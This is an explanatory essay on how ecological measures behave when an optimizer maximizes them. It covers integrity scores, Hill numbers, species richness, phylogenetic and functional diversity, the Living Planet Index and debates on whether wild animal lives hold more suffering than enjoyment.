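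Marris and Rohwer (2022), in *The concept of ecological integrity may have been useful*, hold that the usefulness of integrity would not make it real or morally valuable. An inspector looking for polluted streams needs it only to be useful. But an optimizer would pursue integrity even where it no longer indicated anything else that people value, so using it as the sole objective requires a defence of its value in itself. Leopold's land ethic provides one, but Taylor's view does not, because it gives worth only to individual organisms.

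### Sums, products and minimum rules

Suppose an index scores composition, structure and function from 0 to 1. The table compares three ways of combining them at three hypothetical woods.

| Wood | Composition | Structure | Function | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly damaged native wood | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Tall, productive wood with few native species | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
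| Engineered wood with no native species | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Averages and sums rank the engineered woodland above the damaged native one. Multiplying the factors corrects this, because a zero in any factor makes the whole score zero. But a 10% gain in one factor still offsets a 9% loss in another, so the product ranks the woodland with few native species slightly above the evenly damaged one.

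Taking the minimum ranks the evenly damaged wood first and directs effort to the worst component, but it gives no reason to protect the others. If a wood's scores went from 0.5, 1 and 1 to 0.51, 0.51 and 0.51, its overall score would rise. A safer rule would set a floor for every component and average the scores only for sites that clear all the floors. England's habitat condition scores and ecosystem condition accounts also combine different measurements, so their designers face similar choices.

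No rule for combining scores can correct a misleading component. *Ecosystem antifragility* describes an ecosystem that has lost many animals and has only one species left performing some function. The ecosystem can keep a high integrity score because that species still performs the function, but a disturbance that harmed the species would end the function.

### Natural ranges in a warming climate

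Many integrity scores compare an ecosystem with a range of reference values rather than a single one. *Quantifying Ecological Integrity of Terrestrial Systems* defines integrity as the extent to which an ecosystem's composition, structure and function fall within their natural range of variation, the values likely to occur without human disturbance. In North America, ecologists often estimate this range from the period before European settlement and treat it as a probability distribution.

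A target range removes some bad incentives. A program that had to match one historical figure for tree cover might put out every fire in a pine forest that needs fire. Costanza uses a pine forest that has grown too dense through fire suppression as an example of a system that is productive and organized but liable to collapse. With a range, an ordinary fire would not lower the program's score.

An optimizer could still keep every measurement at the poor end of its range, where the least effort is needed. If ten measurements varied independently, all ten would fall in their poorest 5% about once in ten trillion observations, yet the site would pass if each were checked separately. Real measurements are correlated, so the combination would be less rare than that, but still very unusual, and scoring the measurements jointly would reveal it. Scoring them over several decades would also show whether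 the program was holding constant something that used to fluctuate.

A historical range also reflects a historical climate, so it shares MSA's problem with species that the climate no longer suits. If a trout stream warmed by three degrees, a program could keep the stream's fish score perfect by pumping in cold groundwater and restocking trout every spring. The stream would still have lost its integrity, defined as self-renewal, because the trout would vanish soon after the pumps stopped.

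Plumptre and colleagues report that conservationists discussed this problem in 2021 while revising the criteria for Key Biodiversity Areas, sites important to the survival of nature worldwide. Participants suggested allowing some turnover of species, especially as the climate changes, and aiming to keep every level of the food chain instead of a fixed list of species. A program could then let warm-water predators replace the trout, but it could also replace a rare predator with a common one that was cheaper to keep. Counting only replacements that arrived without help would prevent that swap, but the program would get no credit for moving a snail or a slow-spreading plant that could not reach a cooler valley by itself.

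## Maximizing species, evolutionary branches or traits

Unlike most integrity scores, diversity measures don't tie an optimizer to a reference state or a natural range. They rise with variety, whichever species supply it, so an optimizer that maximizes one may assemble a community that has never existed anywhere. Some philosophers doubt that variety is worth pursuing at all, but maximizing these measures can also produce results that people who do value variety would not want.

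### Counting species and their shares

Species richness gives a species with one individual the same weight as a species with a million. Hill numbers, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, let the user decide how much rare species count. If species i makes up a share pᵢ of all individuals, the Hill number of order q is

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

A higher q gives rare species less weight. When q = 0, each species present adds 1 to the sum, so the result is species richness. The formula is undefined at q = 1, so ecologists use its limit as q approaches 1, which is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). When q = 2, the formula becomes 1/Σpᵢ², which is 1 divided by the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same species.

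Suppose a wood has four bird species with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its diversity is 4 at order 0, about 1.18 at order 1 and about 1.06 at order 2. Each value is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity, so at order 2 the wood barely differs from one with a single species. The hay meadow had five species in both surveys, but its order-2 diversity fell from 3.4 to 2.8 because daisies now make up more than half the individuals.

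In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, Leinster and Meckes (2015) treat the order of a diversity measure as a viewpoint on which scientists differ. If a community loses some rare species but the remaining species become more even in abundance, its diversity falls at order 0 and rises at high orders.

For any order above 0, a Hill number is highest when all species are equally common. A program maximizing it in the original meadow could not add enough skylarks to match the cowslips, because no meadow could feed that many. It could more easily remove organisms, because Hill numbers depend only on each species' share of the total. Leinster and Meckes point out that half of a forest can therefore burn down without changing its diversity. The original meadow had ten skylarks, so cutting each of the other four species to ten individuals would raise its order-2 diversity from 3.4 to 5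 while removing 95% of the plants and animals.

A zoo with ten animals from each of 500 species has a Hill number of 500 at every order. A rainforest with 500 animal species would score lower at every order above 0, because some of its species are common and many are rare.

### Why species richness misleads

Species richness is still the measure a designer would most likely find ready to use. *Accounting for biodiversity impacts of consumption and production* (Avila-Ortega, Jørgensen et al., 2025) reviewed 154 studies that estimate how production and consumption affect biodiversity. Of these, 79% focused on taxonomic diversity (which includes richness), 16% on functional diversity and none on phylogenetic diversity.

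*Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (Fletcher, Green and colleagues, 2025) argues that richness is a poor guide for most conservation purposes. A single individual of a new species raises richness by one, but richness falls by one only when every individual of a resident species is gone. Richness can therefore hold steady or rise while most species decline. An optimizer with a ten-year horizon could count each new species immediately and leave the losses until after the ten years end.

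Richness also doesn't account for which species are present. Fletcher and colleagues reanalysed 33 years of bird records from an abandoned farm in north-east England, where the goal was to let woodland return. The number of woodland bird species and the number of woodland birds both rose, but total richness fell because farmland birds left. A manager maximizing richness might have resumed ploughing. Diversity at order 1 also fell, while diversity at order 2 rose slightly, so the choice of order would have determined whether the project counted as a success.

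A species also counts as present even if its population can't sustain itself. Fletcher and colleagues cite research finding that wildlife-friendly farmland in Costa Rica can hold many species, but that these species are often less likely to breed there than in nearby protected areas.

In Ghana, measuring bird richness leads to different farming advice than measuring the abundance of each species. On 25 plots of one square kilometre, bird richness fell steeply as farm yields rose, which suggests that farmers should use low-yield methods across the whole region. Models of each species' population instead favour high-yield methods on less land, with the rest left wild. If the region produced as much food as in 2007 using only low-yield methods, almost half of the bird species would have populations at least 50% below the level expected without farming. Under the high-yield plan, no species would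 fall that far. Most of the region's endemic and threatened birds also do better under this plan, even though the farmland itself would hold fewer species.

### The length of evolutionary branches

Species richness gives the last survivor of an ancient line the same weight as each of a dozen near-identical relatives. Phylogenetic diversity, which the biologist Daniel Faith introduced in 1992, accounts for evolutionary history by adding up the lengths of the branches that connect a set of species to the root of their evolutionary tree, often measured in millions of years.

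Suppose a tree has three species. Two are sisters that share a stem of length 9 before splitting into tips of length 1 each. The third has a branch of length 10 to itself.

| Species kept | Species richness | Phylogenetic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Both sisters | 2 | 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 |
| One sister and the loner | 2 | 9 + 1 + 10 = 20 |
| All three | 3 | 21 |

If only two species can survive, maximizing phylogenetic diversity means saving the one without a close relative and either of the two sister species. Phylogenetic diversity is also less sensitive than a species count to how taxonomists classify organisms. *Conceptual and empirical advances in Neotropical biodiversity research* points out that species are not universally comparable units, because taxonomists use different concepts and criteria to separate them. If botanists split Rolston's rare mallows into two species, phylogenetic diversity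 would rise only by the length of a short branch.

Phylogenetic diversity is easy to maximize when every species costs the same to save. A greedy rule, which always adds the species that brings the most new branch length, finds the best set of any given size. In many other problems, a greedy rule fails because an early choice rules out a better combination. Pardi and Goldman (2005) proved that the rule works here in *Species Choice for Comparative Genomics*. They were choosing which species' genomes to sequence, which is the same mathematical problem. Mike Steel published a proof the same year.

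The rule works because its first choice, x, has the longest path from the root to a tip. If a set omits x, x's path from the root must at some point leave the branches that the set covers. At least one species in the set, w, also lies beyond that point, and its path from there is no longer than x's, because x has the longest path overall. Replacing w with x therefore never reduces the total. The same argument applies to the second choice once x's branches count as covered, and so on for the rest.

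Even a weak program can therefore find the exact maximum, so any fault in the measure affects its plans immediately. However, phylogenetic diversity is harder to inflate than a count of individuals or species, because nobody can create ten million years of separate evolution.

### Noah's Ark

Real species differ in how much they cost to save, how likely a project is to save them and how much people value them. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, derived a ranking for spending a limited budget. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains its terms:

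R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, such as its evolutionary distance from its nearest relative. U is any other value it has for people, ΔP is how much a project would raise its probability of survival, and C is the project's cost. Species with a high R board the ark. The separate U term reflects a distinction Weitzman drew in an earlier paper on cranes, *What to preserve*. People who defend the whooping crane in the name of diversity often mean that it is beautiful or majestic, whereas diversity concerns how different species are.

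The figures in this example are invented.

| Species | D | U | ΔP | Cost (millions) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure beetle | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Isolated lizard | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Popular bear | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.35 |

A budget of 1.2 million goes to the beetle and the lizard. The bear gets nothing, although its combined value is the highest, because saving it is expensive and unlikely to work. The rarest species may also get nothing. For Rolston's beggar's-tick, D and U would both be close to zero unless someone assigned a value to its existence.

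A program that calculates the ranking only once can also abandon whole branches. While both sisters in the three-species tree are alive, each has a distinctiveness of 1, because losing one would remove only its own tip. A program might therefore abandon both, losing 11 in total. After the first sister died out, the other's distinctiveness would rise to 10, but a fixed list would not show this. The simple formula also leaves out interactions between species, such as a plant that feeds the only butterfly on the ark, unless somebody includes them in U or ΔP.

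Marginal Revolution describes the rule as optimal only to a second-order approximation. Weitzman recommends it as practical enough to guide what people look at when setting priorities, a more modest role than deciding the whole budget automatically.

### Traits, and whether branches capture them

Functional diversity measures the spread of traits in a set of species. A common version, functional richness, plots each species as a point on axes such as size and diet, then takes the volume of the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. For a single trait, this is the range between the lowest and highest values. If a wood's birds weigh between 6 grams and 1 kilogram, the wood can lose every species except the lightest and the heaviest, and its score will not change.

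The case for measuring traits is that they affect what an ecosystem does. *Ecosystem Functions across Trophic Levels Are Linked to Functional and Phylogenetic Diversity* reports that trait-based measures often explain differences in ecosystem function better than species richness does. But somebody has to decide which traits to include and how to weight them. If a measure includes only size and diet, two beetle species that match on both count as duplicates, even if they are active in different months.

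Ecologists lack trait data for many species, so some conservationists have hoped that maximizing phylogenetic diversity would also preserve a wide range of traits. Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, call this hope the phylogenetic gambit. They tested it on more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. From each family or region, they chose sets of species with the greatest phylogenetic diversity, random sets of the same size, and a set chosen to maximize functional richness directly. They then calculated

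S = (FD of phylogenetic sets − FD of random sets) / (FD of best set − FD of random sets)

where FD is functional richness. S averaged 18%. Mazel and colleagues describe this as an 18% gain over random choice, but by their formula it is 18% of the possible improvement. If random sets scored 50 and the best set scored 100, the phylogenetic sets would average 59.

The average gain was positive in 88% of the families and regions, though S ranged from −85% to 92%. In 36% of comparisons between individual sets, the phylogenetic set covered no more traits than the random one. In the Sahara, for example, the cheetah has a close relative, a small desert cat. A phylogenetic set tends to include only one of them, and if it omits the cheetah, it loses an unusual combination of traits. In New Guinea, many bat species diverged long ago but still have similar traits, so phylogenetic sets include them for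 their long branches but gain little functional diversity.

*Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* (Owen, Gumbs and colleagues, 2019) objects that this was the wrong test. Mazel and colleagues used four traits for mammals and birds and six for fish, whereas phylogenetic diversity is supposed to preserve features of every kind, including undiscovered ones. For instance, Tasmanian devil milk contains a substance that fights antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which data on diet and body size would not have revealed.

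In their reply to Owen's group, Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2019) agree that they studied a limited set of traits and say they never called for abandoning phylogenetic diversity. They argue that hypotheses need data, not anecdotes, and that the next step is to test other traits. However, nobody can test whether a measure preserves unrecorded features.

Later evidence has not settled the question. *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions* (2023) calls phylogenetic diversity "only a loose proxy for functioning" but describes trait measures as more uncertain, because researchers have to estimate many missing trait values. It used both measures and found consistent global trends. This agreement supports using either one to describe forests, but does not show that maximizing one would maximize the other.

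Owen's objection matters more when an optimizer chooses the species. A program that maximized four recorded traits would preserve others only by chance, and would drop a species with an undiscovered medicine if its recorded traits, such as size and diet, matched those of another species. Maximizing phylogenetic diversity spreads the choice across the whole evolutionary tree without requiring a list of valuable features. Phylogenetic diversity is a weak proxy for the traits that Mazel and colleagues measured, but maximizing it may still be a sensible precaution when we don't know which traits will matter.

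### What maximization does to abundances

Functional richness ignores how common each species is. Rao's quadratic entropy combines abundance with dissimilarity:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between species i and j. Q is the average dissimilarity of two individuals picked at random. According to *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026), if aᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the species' traits, Q is exactly twice the variance of traits in the community.

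Variance is greatest when values are split evenly between the two extremes. Suppose a lake has equal numbers of three fish species that are 10, 20 and 30 centimetres long. If dissimilarity is the squared difference in length, Q is about 133. If the middle species dies out and the other two each make up half of the fish, Q rises to 200, the maximum for these species. *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) says that species with a share of zero at the maximum "cannot survive" within the model. An optimizer that controlled the lake would have a reason to remove the middle species.

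Leinster and Meckes study a family of diversity measures that includes Hill numbers and a version of Rao's entropy. These measures use a similarity between each pair of species, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). A species' ordinariness is its average similarity to the individuals in the community. Diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness, and a parameter q, called the order, determines the kind of average. Building on a result in Leinster's *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009), they prove that for any list of species, a single mix of abundances maximizes diversity at every order.

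In that mix, all the species still present are equally ordinary. Every kind of average gives the same result when the numbers are equal, so the mix has the same diversity at every order. The diversity of any other mix stays the same or falls as the order rises. So if this mix is the most diverse at the lowest order, no other mix can be more diverse at a higher one. The theorem requires species A to be as similar to species B as B is to A, which is not true of some phylogenetic measures.

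Ecologists who choose different orders can thus rank today's meadows differently and still have the same ideal meadow, provided that species abundances can be set freely. The exception is order 0 when species are treated as completely dissimilar, because any mix that contains every species then reaches the maximum. The order also matters when a manager can't set abundances freely, which is nearly always the case.

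For a pond with one newt species and two similar frog species, Leinster and Meckes calculate that diversity is highest with 47.8% newts and 26.1% of each frog, which may look reasonable. But the most diverse mix can also exclude some species. They defend this result with the example of a forest that has one oak species and eleven pine species, all equally common. Removing a pine species leaves the forest less dominated by pines, so its diversity may rise.

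Rolston would object that each pine is a separate line of descent. Leinster and Meckes write that anyone who highly values the distinction between species should set the similarities between them close to zero. Every species is guaranteed a place in the ideal mix if all similarities are below 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of species. For the twelve trees, the limit is about 9%, but for a marsh with 400 species it is about 0.25%, and few people would consider two pines so dissimilar. Taking similarities from an evolutionary tree is more practical, since Leinster and Meckes prove that the ideal mix then keeps every species, however many there are.

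### Communities that would score well

Adding alien species easily raises most diversity measures. The garden lupin kept the meadow's richness at five after the skylark disappeared. An optimizer maximizing phylogenetic diversity would add species more distantly related to those already present. One ginkgo would add far more branch length than a rare native daisy, because its lineage split from that of flowering plants before flowering plants existed.

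Mixing habitats can have a similar effect without imported species. Suppose a forest has 60 bird species, and clearing half of it leaves 50 of them and attracts 30 farmland species. Richness rises to 80, although the 10 lost species may be ones that live only in deep forest. Fletcher and colleagues report that apparent benefits of breaking up forest or other land cover often become harms when researchers map the habitat each species needs.

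Raising local richness can also reduce global richness. If ten islands each had 20 species found nowhere else, replacing those species with the same 40 widespread species on every island would double each island's richness but reduce the total across the islands from 200 to 40.

Maximizing phylogenetic diversity can fail in the same way, because managers can make the best choice in every region and still lose a species worldwide. Owen and colleagues examined 94 threatened corals across 141 reef regions, assuming that managers in each region saved the species with the longest unshared evolutionary branches. If each region could save fewer than ten species, 72 of the corals would be chosen in at least one region. The other 22 would be chosen only if regions could save more, and one, *Acropora plumosa*, would not be chosen anywhere unless every region could save 57 species.

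Measuring global richness or global phylogenetic diversity would correct this, but a species could then count as present as long as one population survived anywhere. By default, a population in a zoo would count as much as one spread across a continent. If frozen seeds and cells also count, an optimizer could store a sample of every species and convert the land to other uses, which would halt the process that Rolston values.

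Engineered organisms would affect each measure differently. A laboratory that produced a thousand new plant species would raise species richness by a thousand. Phylogenetic diversity would hardly change if branch lengths represented years, but it could rise considerably if they represented genetic change, since the laboratory could rewrite large parts of a genome. Functional richness has no upper limit unless its trait values are restricted, so a single oversized animal could extend the range of body mass more than all the native species together.

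A designer could rule out many of these results by counting only native species with self-sustaining wild populations, and by scoring each species' chance of surviving across its whole range. Existing tools already do part of this. The EDGE of Existence programme at the Zoological Society of London, where some of Owen's group work, combines evolutionary distinctiveness with extinction risk. Fletcher and colleagues point to two metrics, LIFE and STAR, that summarise extinction risks species by species. Such an objective would protect the skylark better than richness does. But once a species was safe, extra individuals would add almost nothing to the score, so an optimizer could shrink every population to the smallest size its model classed as secure.

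## Wildlife abundance and the suffering of wild animals

An optimizer that had to raise an abundance index could not shrink every population to the smallest secure size, because each loss of animals would lower its score. The Living Planet Index (LPI) is the best-known abundance index, and most conservationists would welcome a rise in it. Whether the rise would also be good for the animals depends on how well their lives go, which no abundance index measures.

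### How the LPI averages populations

For the LPI, a population is a group of animals of one species that people have monitored in one place over time. Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, describe how the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) turns these records into an index. For each population, ZSL estimates the change from one year to the next, usually written as a logarithm:

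λ = log₁₀(N₂ / N₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the population's sizes in the two years. The index starts at 1 in 1970. For each later year, ZSL averages λ over populations, then over species and larger groups, and multiplies the previous year's index by 10 to the power of that average. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios.

Suppose a fish population falls from 1,000 to 10 while a frog population rises from 1 to 100. The ratios of new to old population are 0.01 and 100, and their geometric mean is √(0.01 × 100) = 1. If the two species have equal weight, the index doesn't change, although the total number of animals has fallen from 1,001 to 110.

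This is a sensible way to watch for extinctions. Losing 90 of the last 100 rhinos matters more to most people than losing 90 mice out of a million, and a geometric mean reflects the difference. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* defends the index as sensitive to declines in abundance, which come before extinctions. But an optimizer would look for the cheapest proportional gains, which are usually in tiny populations. Releasing 99 captive-bred frogs at the pond would make up for the loss of 990 fish.

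The index's weights would also affect which animals an optimizer favoured. ZSL gives land, freshwater and sea equal weight in the global index, and within each region it weights groups of animals by their share of known species. For land animals in Central and South America, reptiles and amphibians together have a weight of 48% and mammals 13%, so the same proportional gain counts nearly four times as much in reptiles and amphibians as in mammals. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) found an average decline of 58% between 1970 and 2012 with weights and 20% without them.

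Local extinction needs special treatment because zero has no logarithm. If a series contains a zero, ZSL adds 1% of the series' average to every count. It also limits any change between consecutive years to a factor of ten. For a species with a single monitored population and only two counts, 100 and 0, the adjusted counts are 100.5 and 0.5, a 201-fold fall. If the counts are ten years apart, ZSL spreads the fall over the decade and it counts in full, as a 99.5% decline. If they are one year apart, the limit applies and the extinction counts as a 90% decline, so an optimizer that expected to lose a population anyway would score better by losing it quickly.

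### A 73% decline

The LPI's 73% decline comes from its 2026 edition, which covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species between 1970 and 2022, according to ZSL's *Living Planet Index* page. The decline is 85% for freshwater populations and 95% for those in Latin America and the Caribbean. Half of the populations are stable or growing, but the other half fell steeply enough to outweigh them, Scripps News (2026) reported.

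The figure is equivalent to an average fall of about 2.5% a year. It does not mean that the world has 73% fewer wild animals, that 73% of species are in decline or that 73% of populations have vanished, and it does not cover insects or plants. Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) notes that it is especially sensitive to changes in populations that are already small. For example, the number of tigers grew from about 3,200 in 2010 to 5,700 in 2025, and the same proportional rise in a population of 32 would count just as much.

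### The dispute over the decline

Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, examined an earlier version of the data, in which the average decline was more than 50%. When they removed the 2.4% of populations that were declining most steeply (354 of 14,700), the average became a slight increase. When they instead removed the same share of the fastest-growing populations, the average decline deepened to 71%.

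The first result shows how few populations can drive the average, but it doesn't show that the decline is an illusion, because deleting the worst cases will improve any average. Leung and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that separates extreme trends from typical ones. About 1% of populations were in extreme decline and 0.4% in extreme growth, and the other 98.6% had no average trend worldwide. There were still strong declines among typical populations of birds and freshwater mammals in the Indo-Pacific region. Deinet and colleagues tested the 2024 index by removing the most extreme 10% of trends in each direction. This reduced the decline from 73% to 61%, a much smaller effect than one-sided trimming has.

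Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, argue that the method exaggerates declines. In one of their examples, surveyors counting a stable population of three animals record 3 and then 5 in one pair of years, and 3 and then 1 in another. The errors cancel out, but the geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, so the index falls by a quarter. This problem affects longer series less because ZSL smooths them. Leaving out series with only two records reduced the decline in the index by 14.3%.

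They also found that a few early records can shift all later values of the index, since each year's value is a multiple of the previous year's. Four counts of one viper population, made between 1974 and 1977, turned a 72% rise for land vertebrates in Europe and northern Asia into a 17% fall. ZSL has since excluded that population.

In *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, by McRae, Marconi and colleagues, ZSL's researchers object that Toszogyova's group switched off the tenfold limit and kept overlapping surveys that ZSL removes. They also argue that excluding short series replaces one bias with another. Treating zeros as missing and dropping series with fewer than five records removes 79% of the land populations in the American tropics but only 18% in Europe and northern Asia. Excluding series with two records would also discard evidence that 42 species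 of African birds of prey have declined over 20 to 40 years. When they started the index in 1980, 1990 or 2000 instead of 1970, they found a yearly decline of between 2.5% and 2.8% each time.

Starting the index later addresses the concern about sparse data from the 1970s, but not the concern about short series and zeros, because these versions all treat those in the same way.

In their reply, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova point out that ZSL's decisions to keep sparse series, weight by species richness and count zeros as steep declines all lower the index. They would leave zeros out of an index built on multiplication and study extinctions separately. They also concede that they can't tell whether the true decline is less severe, and McRae and colleagues agree that there is no benchmark for checking. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity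 catastrophes*, call the LPI inappropriate and misleading, and expect it to harm practical conservation.

The disputed choices matter less when the index is used as a warning than they would if it were an objective, because both sides think some populations are in serious trouble. A program that could influence the method could raise its score just by treating zeros as missing data. Even if it couldn't, it would have reason to concentrate on a few hundred extreme populations, which would be worthwhile if their declines were real but a waste of effort if the declines were counting errors.

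### Which animals the numbers favour

Counting individual animals also gives more weight to small species, because the food that supports one elephant can support thousands of mice. *Energy flows reveal declining ecosystem functions by animals across Africa* (Loft, Oliveras Menor et al., 2025) avoids this by estimating how much food energy wild birds and mammals consume. South of the Sahara, the total has fallen to 64% (54–74%) of its level around 1700. Energy use by large plant-eaters has fallen by 72%. Birds and mammals under 3 kilograms now account for 78% of the total, up from 69%, while the share of animals over 65 kilograms has dropped from 16% to 7%. In croplands, birds may eat more seed than they used to.

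A program maximizing total abundance would push this shift much further. Being numerous does not in itself make small animals count for more in the LPI, but fast population growth raises the index, and small animals tend to multiply fastest. They usually do so by having many young, most of which die early. For people who care about the animals themselves, which kinds of animal an optimizer multiplies therefore matters at least as much as how many.

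### The argument from reproduction

In a population of stable size, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. If a pair of fish produces 1,000 young in a lifetime, about 998 of them die before breeding, from starvation, cold, disease or predation. Suppose each of these short lives contains slightly more bad than good and has a value of −1. Together they total −998, so the two survivors' lives must average at least +499 for the total across all 1,000 offspring not to be negative.

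If each pair has 1,000 young, of which two survive, and a survivor's life is worth +100 and an early death −1, the balance for each pair's young is 200 − 998 = −798. A conservation project that raised the population from one pair to ten and kept it there would count as a tenfold success on the LPI, but it would lower the balance from −798 to −7,980 per generation. If the population grew tenfold in one generation, 20 of the 1,000 young would survive, and that generation's balance would be 2,000 − 980 = +1,020. But growth has to end, and the larger population then produces ten times as many early deaths per generation as before.

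The philosopher Oscar Horta argues in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010) that suffering probably outweighs happiness in nature, because most animals belong to species that have far more young than can survive. He holds that people should help wild animals when they can, as they would help humans in the same position.

The arithmetic about deaths is hard to dispute for any species with a stable population, but the conclusion also depends heavily on the two values assigned to lives. If 900 of the young die as eggs or larvae that can't feel anything, only 98 deaths count, and each survivor needs +49 to offset them. If all the early deaths count, but each counts as −0.01, a survivor needs about +5.

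### Ng's model and its correction

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to derive the balance of enjoyment and suffering in wild animals from evolution. He treated enjoyment and suffering as rewards and punishments that push animals to survive and breed. Feelings use up an animal's resources, so he reasoned that natural selection should produce the largest difference between the feelings of success and failure that those resources allow. Ng concluded that under plausible conditions suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature.

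More than twenty years later, Zach Groff found an error in the derivation and corrected it together with Ng. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, report that the corrected model no longer supports the conclusion and leaves the balance open. For every animal that succeeds, n animals fail. Each success costs C_E and each failure C_S, and the average cost per animal must equal a budget M. In their illustration, both feelings grow with diminishing returns:

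enjoyment = ln(αC_E + 1), suffering = ln(αC_S + 1)

where α is the amount of feeling an animal gets for a given cost. Maximizing the sum of the two gives

enjoyment of a success = ln[(αM + 1)(n + 1) / 2]

suffering of a failure = ln[(αM + 1)(n + 1) / 2n]

When failures are common, strong suffering uses a lot of resources in total because so many animals experience it. Selection therefore makes enjoyment intense for the few that succeed and suffering milder for the many that fail. Ng's conclusion would follow only if the number of failures always outweighed this difference in intensity. The table shows the formulas' results for animals with a weaker (αM = 1) and a stronger (αM = 3) capacity for feeling.

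| αM | Failures per success | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of each failure | Total suffering | Average welfare per animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| 1 | 499 | 6.21 | 0.002 | 1.00 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 7.19 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 499 | 6.91 | 0.70 | 346.88 | −0.68 |

The rows with 499 failures per success describe the fish family above. With the weaker capacity, a survivor's enjoyment is about 3,100 times a failure's suffering, well over the 499 times required to offset the suffering of all the failures. With the stronger capacity, it is about 10 times as great, so total suffering exceeds total enjoyment. Average welfare is zero in both cases when there is one failure per success, so a higher failure rate can improve welfare, as it does with the weaker capacity, or worsen it, as it does with the stronger one.

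People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which might suggest that suffering takes fewer biological resources to produce than enjoyment. Groff and Ng reply that a loss in the wild is more likely to threaten survival than an equal gain is to secure it. An animal could therefore reasonably avoid losses more strongly even if both feelings took the same resources to produce.

The model relies on strong assumptions. Selection can adjust feelings only where they change behaviour, and they cannot change the behaviour of a larva that is eaten seconds after hatching. Nobody has measured α or M for any species. In a post on the correction, *How much do wild animals suffer?*, Groff wrote that the paper does not show that enjoyment predominates but gives reason for caution about earlier work. The debate has continued with the posts *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* in August 2025 and *Don't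 overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* in February 2026.

### In defence of wild lives

Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) that wild animals may often have much better lives than Horta and others suppose. Many of the young that die may be too undeveloped to suffer much, and a quick death is a small part of even a short life. Animals that live longer may enjoy playing, exploring, eating and socializing. Browning and Veit think both sides are mostly relying on intuition without better methods for measuring welfare in the wild.

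The existing evidence may also be biased towards negative experiences. A report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quotes a review of animal welfare science which found that the field had studied these at the expense of positive ones. Researchers have long tried to reduce pain and distress, so they know more about how to detect them. Veit (2025) notes in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* that Darwin devoted a book to emotions in 1872. Scientists then paid little attention to animal emotions while behaviorism was dominant, and interest has grown only in recent decades.

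These replies are strongest for fish, frogs and insects whose young die within hours, and weaker for mammals and birds, whose young are more likely to be sentient and may take days to starve. A bird that raises ten chicks over its life loses about eight of them before they breed. Under the earlier scoring, the two survivors need only +4 each to offset those deaths, but −1 may be far too mild for a chick that starves in the nest. So species can differ in whether additional animals add more happiness or more suffering, and a general rise in abundance could do either.

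### A triangular affair

In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), J. Baird Callicott, who defended Leopold's land ethic, described the conflict between environmental and animal ethics as a triangle. At one corner are people who give moral standing only to humans, and at another are those who extend it to every animal that can suffer. Callicott pointed out that both groups care about individuals. At the third corner are those who hold the land ethic and instead judge actions by their effect on the living community. The land ethic may require people to shoot deer that are destroying a forest's plants, even though the deer, unlike the plants, can suffer.

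Callicott also denied that pain is simply bad, because it warns an animal of danger, and a wild mammal that never felt any would soon die. A sentientist, who thinks that only beings capable of experience matter morally in their own right, can accept that pain is useful and still count it as bad for the animal. Much of the pain at issue in the reproduction argument isn't useful, because the young animal dies whatever it learns.

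Mark Sagoff argued in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce* (1984) that nobody can consistently be both an environmentalist and an animal liberationist. If suffering is what matters, he reasoned, people should rescue wild animals from starvation and predators, and might do best to turn wilderness areas into humanely run farms. Sagoff intended environmentalists to reject this conclusion, but a program required to minimize animal suffering could adopt it as a plan.

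Callicott later regretted drawing the contrast so sharply. In a 1988 essay, he borrowed Mary Midgley's idea that people and domestic animals have long lived in mixed communities. He argued that owners have duties of care to a dog or a cow because it belongs to such a community. A wild deer belongs to the biotic community, so people owe it respect but not protection from wolves. This removes some of the conflict but does not satisfy a sentientist, for whom a starving deer suffers as much as a starving dog.

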